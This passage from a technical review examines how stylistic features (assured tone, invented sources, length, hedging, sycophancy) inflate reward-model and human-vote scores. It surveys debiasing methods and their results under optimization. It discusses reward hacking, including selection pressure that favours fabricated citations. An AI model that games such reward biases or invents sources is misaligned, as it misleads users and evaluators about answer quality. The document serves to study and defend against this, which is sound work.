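| Real source | A real, relevant source appears in the same place | Rise or no change |
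| Paraphrase | The wording changes, but the tone and sources do not | No change |
| Weaker reasoning | An irrelevant remark replaces a necessary premise | Fall |

The paraphrase shows whether rewriting alone affects the verdict. The weaker argument tests whether raters respond to reasoning at all. If they do not, finding no bias toward assurance would give little reason to trust their verdicts. A version with both an assured tone and an invented source would show whether the two reinforce each other.

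If the assured version won 56% of the time, a model could gain about 42 Elo points from its tone, and the length control would not remove any of that gain. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% probability takes about 780 independent comparisons. The evaluator would need more in practice, because verdicts on the same argument tend to be similar.

Confidence is hard to separate from content in a moral argument. "Quite clearly she must" is a stronger claim than "I think she should", and it may or may not be justified. The evaluator can therefore include both questions on which almost everyone agrees, such as whether it is wrong to torture an animal for fun, and questions on which thoughtful people differ. Confident wording might be acceptable on the first kind, but it should not raise the score on the second. If it raises scores equally on both, raters are probably responding to the tone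 itself.

A rater who believes that an invented survey is real has a sensible reason to find the argument stronger. To test for this, the evaluator can ask half the raters to check the sources before voting. If responses with invented sources lose their advantage in that group, checking sources is a better remedy than adding a citation count to the regression, which would penalize real sources too. Afterwards, the evaluator should tell all the human raters which sources were invented.

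If the site uses language-model judges, there is already reason to expect both effects. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested nine models as judges of factual questions and added misleading cues, including appeals to authority. With the authority cue, DeepSeek-V3 was 50.5% accurate. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that overconfidence bias persisted in five strong reward models. The size of these effects for moral arguments is still unknown.

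The second stage adds optimization. A model writes 64 arguments on each of several hundred new questions, and the evaluator selects the best by raw score and the best by length-controlled score. If 2% of the arguments contain an invented source, a set of 64 has a 73% chance of including at least one. Selection could therefore make invented sources common among the selected arguments even though they are rare in the full set.

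The evaluator then compares the two sets of selected arguments for length, how confident they sound and how much they agree with the user's stated view, and checks whether each source exists. To measure reasoning separately from style, new raters see only each argument's premises and conclusion, all written in the same plain wording and with any invented sources removed. They judge whether the conclusion follows and whether the argument answers the main objection. If a language model prepares these outlines, someone should check a sample by hand, because the model might fix weak reasoning as it summarizes.

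The evaluator repeats the second stage with a model from another family and then with a short reinforcement-learning run. If the controlled score selects more invented sources than the raw score does, without better reasoning, the control has shifted optimization pressure from length to invented sources. If both scores select invented sources equally often, and more often than they appear in the drafts, the control neither causes nor prevents the problem.

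## Which controls hold up better?

Nobody has yet shown that a control keeps a score accurate for every stylistic feature after a policy trains heavily against that score. Some methods do better than a fixed length penalty or a fitted calibration, and researchers have tested a few of them with reinforcement learning. Most of these methods change the reward model, so they can protect a score used in training. A ranking built from human votes has no reward model to change, so its operator has to rely on regression or on fairer comparisons, such as between answers of similar length.

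### Removing a direction from a reward model

A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, called activations, and computes the reward from the final layer of them. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in this space that corresponds to a bias, then delete it. They start with pairs of responses that differ mainly in the biased feature, such as a wordy and a concise version of the same correct solution. If $\bar{h}^+$ is the average activation with the feature and $\bar{h}^-$ the average without it, the direction, called a difference-of-means probe, is

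$$p = \frac{\bar{h}^+ - \bar{h}^-}{\lVert \bar{h}^+ - \bar{h}^- \rVert}$$

For each new response with activation $h$, they subtract the part that lies along the probe:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, nothing remains along that direction. To remove several biases, they first make the probes perpendicular to one another.

They tested the length probe on grade-school math problems. A small Llama model wrote a concise correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a wordy rewrite of the correct one (477 words). The table shows how often five reward models preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one, before and after they removed the length direction.

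| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Wordy correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Allen Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The older DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of about the same length, but it scored wordy solutions higher. The four newer models, whose developers had curated their training data against length bias, scored wordy solutions lower. The Allen model lost 25 points of accuracy when the correct solution was wordy, often scoring a short incorrect one higher. Mistakes in the rewrites may exaggerate this penalty, but removing the length direction recovered most of the loss for three of the four models, which suggests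 that much of it was due to length.

On the more varied responses in RewardBench 2, the same intervention lowered DeBERTa's correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 but raised the Allen model's from 0.37 to 0.44. An evaluator who judged the intervention by this correlation would conclude that it failed on the Allen model, even though it made that model much better at recognizing long correct solutions.

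Hedging had a similarly large effect. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers to questions from four benchmarks. When only the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. With the uncertainty direction removed, each model lost less than 2 points on average.

An ideal reward model would still prefer a direct answer when it can identify the answer as correct. Skywork Qwen 8B kept some of this preference. It preferred the direct version of the correct answer 56% to 74% of the time on questions it could answer, depending on the benchmark, and 32% to 61% of the time on questions it got wrong.

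Removing a direction completely can also destroy useful information. In another test, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the label a reward model preferred correlated with its accuracy. For Skywork Qwen 8B, fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork Llama 8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing them at half strength left it unchanged. The right strength therefore differs between models, and finding it requires questions with known answers.

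The method also reduced position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because of its place in a list. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. For Skywork Llama 8B, it stayed at about 7.6.

Sycophancy was much harder to remove. All five reward models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion at least 24% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer. On a set of reasoning tasks, removing an "agreement" direction cut Skywork Qwen 8B's rate of wrong agreement from 37% to 16%, but it also cut helpful agreement, where the user was right and the model had been wrong, from 57% to 17%. With the Allen model on mathematics, helpful agreement fell from 96% to 28% and wrong agreement rose from 76% to 89%.

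Fein and colleagues found a plausible reason. A linear classifier was poor at distinguishing agreement with a correct claim from agreement with an incorrect one (AUROC 0.49 to 0.77), but better at distinguishing wordy solutions from concise ones (0.84 to 1.00). If a reward model represents both kinds of agreement similarly, removing one would also remove the other.

They also tested whether reward models favor text that resembles a particular language model's writing. For each response, they measured how much more likely it was under one language model than under nine others. The correlations with reward averaged only about 0.1, but all five reward models favored text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Answer quality may explain some of this preference, since good answers may happen to resemble that model's.

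Fein and colleagues classify this bias as resistant to a linear fix because style is entangled with content. Their evidence is weaker here than for sycophancy, because removing a single direction reduced a classifier's ability to detect the style to close to chance for four of the five reward models.

Removing the length, position and uncertainty directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. But the statistical test is lenient: it only rules out a loss of 5 points or more, which is about the spread among the five best models on that leaderboard. The length probe also did well in the best-of-64 comparison described earlier, but Fein and colleagues did not train a policy against any of the corrected reward models.

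### Separating length from quality during training

An older approach trains the reward model to keep length apart from the start. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs, a quality reward $r_Q$ and a length reward $r_L$. The sum of the two has to predict which response people preferred, while an additional loss pushes the length information into one output:

$$\left|\rho(r_Q, L)\right| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

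Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of training examples. The loss is lowest when $r_Q$ is uncorrelated with length and $r_L$ is perfectly correlated with it. The developer then discards $r_L$ and trains the policy with reinforcement learning on $r_Q$ alone.

Chen and colleagues tested this with two reinforcement-learning algorithms and many settings. They compared the highest judge score each method reached at each average response length, rather than relying on one adjusted score. The two-output reward model did better than an ordinary one, even when they put more effort into tuning the ordinary one with a length penalty and a cap on rewards.

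They also explain why a fixed penalty is hard to set. The right size depends on how reward varies with length among the policy's current responses, and that relationship changes during training. This change could explain why the carefully tuned penalty in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* stopped keeping length stable.

The method shares a weakness with the calibration by Huang and colleagues. It computes the correlation across different prompts, so $r_Q$ could still favor longer or shorter responses to the same prompt. It also targets only length, and only linear relationships with it. If useful detail makes answers longer, $r_Q$ has to reward that detail less or offset the reward elsewhere.

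In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to remove nonlinear relationships too. They penalize an estimate of mutual information, which is zero only when two quantities are independent. A small classifier predicts from the reward model's activations which of two responses is longer, and training pushes the reward model to make this prediction harder.

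The correlation between reward and length on *RM-Bench* fell only from 0.533 to 0.468, about 12%, though this was still the lowest correlation among the methods compared. It started at 0.533 even though the preferred responses in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones. Developers evidently can't rule out length bias in a reward model just because its training data don't favor long answers.

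The method did much better on biases the researchers planted. They added training examples that wrongly favored bold text or lists, and an ordinary reward model then preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 93% of the time. Their method lowered both figures to about 52%. A planted bias is easier to remove because its label is exact and it is unrelated to quality.

Li, Cheng and colleagues also trained policies with PPO. The policy trained from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 679 tokens per response, compared with 754 for the baseline, and a judge gave it a 54.3% win rate against the baseline. Its average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose by 3.4 points, but by only 0.9 points when one trivia test is excluded. Responses got shorter without a loss of ability, which is a better result than one would expect from the small change in correlation.

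### Suppressing several features at once

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) control for length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text without retraining the reward model. For each feature, they find the neurons whose activity correlates with it most strongly. When the model scores a new response, they replace those neurons' values with typical ones, so the neurons no longer respond to that response's style. The change affects less than 2% of neurons.

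The table compares this with two length corrections on *RM-Bench*, where style favors the correct response in easy pairs and the incorrect one in hard pairs. All figures are for the reward model FsfairX.

| Control | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| Calibration by Huang and colleagues | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| Neuron intervention | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |

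The calibration reversed the bias, so the reward model did far better when the correct response was the plainer one. The neuron intervention avoided this reversal, mostly because it changed very little. With a second reward model, it raised accuracy on hard pairs by only 2 points.

Shinoda and colleagues then used the corrected reward models to label preference data and trained two policies on each set of labels. The neuron intervention raised the length-controlled win rate in all four cases and the raw win rate in three, while average length changed by about 2% or less. In all four cases, the plain length penalty produced the highest length-controlled win rate but lowered the raw win rate. With Llama 3 and their smaller reward model, for example, the penalty raised the length-controlled rate from 37.5% to 44.5% and lowered the raw rate from 47.5% to 40.2%.

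Which control is better depends on whether the longer answers won more often because they were better, and neither win rate can show that. The 70-billion-parameter reward model in the same study had the highest accuracy on both reward-model benchmarks, but policies trained on its labels were not consistently better than those trained on labels from the small corrected models.

### Controls that don't need a list of biases

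Every method so far requires someone to name the bias first. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) instead have a language model name the qualities that should matter, such as accuracy and relevance. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of examples to the training data. In the first, a language model improves or worsens a single quality of a response, and the better version is labeled as preferred. In the second, two responses are paired with an unrelated question that neither helps answer, and the pair is labeled a tie.

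The ties should teach the reward model to ignore style. If a rewrite for accuracy also made a response longer, labeling the same pair a tie under an unrelated question should teach the model not to reward the extra length. But a reward model could fit both kinds of examples by rewarding length only when a response is relevant. Crome also depends on a complete list of qualities and on rewrites that change little besides the intended quality.

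Srivastava and colleagues report up to 5.4% higher average accuracy on RewardBench, with larger gains on safety and reasoning. They also report consistent gains as N increased under best-of-N selection, though best-of-N selection is a milder test than reinforcement learning.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, name neither biases nor qualities. Their reward is a sum over hidden factors,

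$$r = \sum_k \theta_k \Phi_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is how strongly factor $k$ appears in the response and $\Phi_k$ is its weight, shared by all responses. Neither can be negative, and training pushes most of them toward zero. The idea is that factors reflecting superficial cues will end up with almost no weight.

On the hard pairs of *RM-Bench*, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123, a far larger drop than in Li, Cheng and colleagues' own test. Yet the published averages imply that accuracy on those pairs rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, still well below chance. Accuracy on easy pairs rose by 6.5 points, which widened the gap between the two. As with the pooled calibration, a much lower correlation did not mean that the reward model had stopped favoring the more elaborate response within a pair.

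Duan and colleagues also trained two policies with PPO and report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points on standard benchmarks. But their baseline averages include a difficult ninth benchmark that the averages for their own method leave out. On the same eight benchmarks, the gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points, and two benchmarks account for nearly all of the 7.5-point gain. In a human comparison of 50 pairs of responses, two experts preferred the first policy 51% of the time and its starting model 31% of the time, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

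A third approach uses a benchmark to specify the bias. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimate how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training pairs would change a reward model's errors on easy, normal and hard pairs. They use these estimates, which they call susceptibilities, to calculate weights that should increase errors on easy pairs, where relying on style helps, and reduce errors on hard pairs. They swap the preferred and rejected responses in the roughly 5% of training pairs that receive negative weights, then retrain the reward model.

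Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on hard pairs and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on easy pairs, while overall accuracy hardly changed. The weights acted mostly on length. Among pairs of nearly equal length, they were almost unrelated to formatting.

This version caused the collapse on safety questions mentioned earlier, in which the reward model stopped scoring full answers above short refusals. Restoring normal weight to 2,112 training pairs that compare full answers with short refusals removed about two thirds of the damage without reducing the gain on hard pairs. These pairs show that a longer response can be preferred because it answers the question.

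A version with separate goals for each subject almost completely avoided the safety problem and raised overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points. This looks like a small Goodhart effect on a style-balanced benchmark, since the score that guided the reweighting improved while a more independent one got worse. Wang, Donoway and Murfet did not train a policy on either reward model. Their method needs about 2,000 GPU-hours for the estimates, although the same weights worked well on a smaller and a larger Gemma model.

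Finding biases automatically also has a theoretical limit. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that under certain conditions, preferences from several raters are enough to separate real qualities from spurious ones. Every rater must care about all the real qualities, and no spurious feature may sway every rater. If all raters like a confident tone, their preferences alone can't show whether confidence is a bias or a quality. A quality that only some raters care about would also count as spurious.

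Ng and colleagues tested a version of their method that is given the spurious feature. In a small experiment with planted sycophancy, its worst-case accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. They did not optimize a policy.

The table compares what each method needs to know and how much optimization it has faced.

| Method | What someone must specify | Test under optimization |
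|---|---|---|
| Removing a direction (Fein and colleagues) | Each bias, with example pairs | Best-of-64, for length |
| Two outputs (Chen and colleagues) | Length | Reinforcement learning |
| Mutual information (Li, Cheng and colleagues) | Each bias, with labels | Reinforcement learning, for length |
| Neuron intervention (Shinoda and colleagues) | Five measurable features | Direct preference optimization |
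| Counterfactual data (Srivastava and colleagues) | The qualities that should matter | Best-of-N |
| Sparse factors (Duan and colleagues) | Nothing | Reinforcement learning and best-of-N |
| Reweighting (Wang, Donoway and Murfet) | A benchmark that varies style | None |

For a developer whose main problem is length, the two-output model and the mutual-information method have the most relevant evidence. Removing a direction requires fewer resources and is the only one of these methods tested directly on hedging, so it seems the best candidate for controlling confidence as well. It still needs a reinforcement-learning test like the one described earlier.

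### Adding more features to a regression

An operator of a public ranking can add tone, vocabulary or expressed confidence to the regression. Suppose a feature adds $b + q$ to a response's log-odds of winning, where $b$ is bias and $q$ is real value to the user. The score is too high by $b$ without a control and too low by $q$ with a full control. Adding the feature therefore helps only if $b$ is larger than $q$, which the operator can't determine from the votes because they can only be used to estimate the sum.

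If firm wording adds 0.2 to a model's log-odds of winning and only 0.05 of that is deserved, a control that subtracts the full 0.2 reduces the error from 26 Elo points to 9. If 0.15 is deserved, the same control increases the error from 9 points to 26. The operator needs outside evidence, such as whether firmly worded answers are more often correct, before deciding how much to subtract.

Controlling more features also reduces the gain from optimization less than proportionally. If ten independent stylistic features sway raters equally, and a policy can move only a fixed distance from its starting model, then the most it can gain from $m$ uncontrolled features, leaving quality aside, is proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. Controlling five of the ten removes only 29% of the possible gain, and controlling nine removes 68%. With nine controlled, the policy can put all its movement into the last feature,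 which then shifts more than three times as far as it did when all ten were uncontrolled.

Real features are neither equal nor independent, but the calculation suggests that controlling for almost all of them can still leave a lot of room to game the metric. It also suggests that an operator should first control for features that are easy to change and have little value to users. Extra spaces between words are a good candidate because a response loses nothing without them. Expressed confidence is a much worse candidate because it can help users judge how far to trust an answer.

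### When style is part of the answer

Style can make an answer more useful. Someone assembling a bookcase may need numbered steps, and someone comparing three phones may need a table. A gentle answer may serve a person who has just had bad news better than an equally accurate blunt one. A score that removes the effect of style therefore predicts how people would rate answers that nobody receives.

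Some of the evidence supports this objection. Caoui estimates that tone, readability and formatting account for almost half of the recent gains in practical guidance. The experiments in this section also show that length can distinguish an answer from a refusal, and that agreement is often correct. Ng and colleagues' definition of a bias could exclude something useful too. They treat every hidden variable that depends on the spurious feature as spurious, so if that feature is length, informativeness would also count as spurious.

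The best defense of style control is that users can change a model's style more easily than its ability. A user who wants a list can ask for one, but can't make a weak model answer correctly by asking it to. Someone choosing a model may therefore reasonably want a ranking that gives little weight to default formatting. This defense is weaker for users who don't know what to ask for, and choosing a suitable format without being told is a real skill.

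A regression like Arena's still gives a model some credit for knowing when to use lists. It subtracts only the average effect of lists, so a model that uses them only where they help will tend to gain more than that average, and the excess counts toward its estimated strength. But the regression also subtracts the average effect when a model writes a list because the user asked for one.

A strong style control is easier to justify in a training reward than in a ranking of models that nobody has tuned against it, provided that the control removes the reward for excess without penalizing the style a user needs. The first few headings may make a long answer easier to use, and the twentieth probably doesn't, but a reward model may keep raising the score for each one added. As training pushes a policy to use more of such a feature, less of each further gain in score reflects a better answer.
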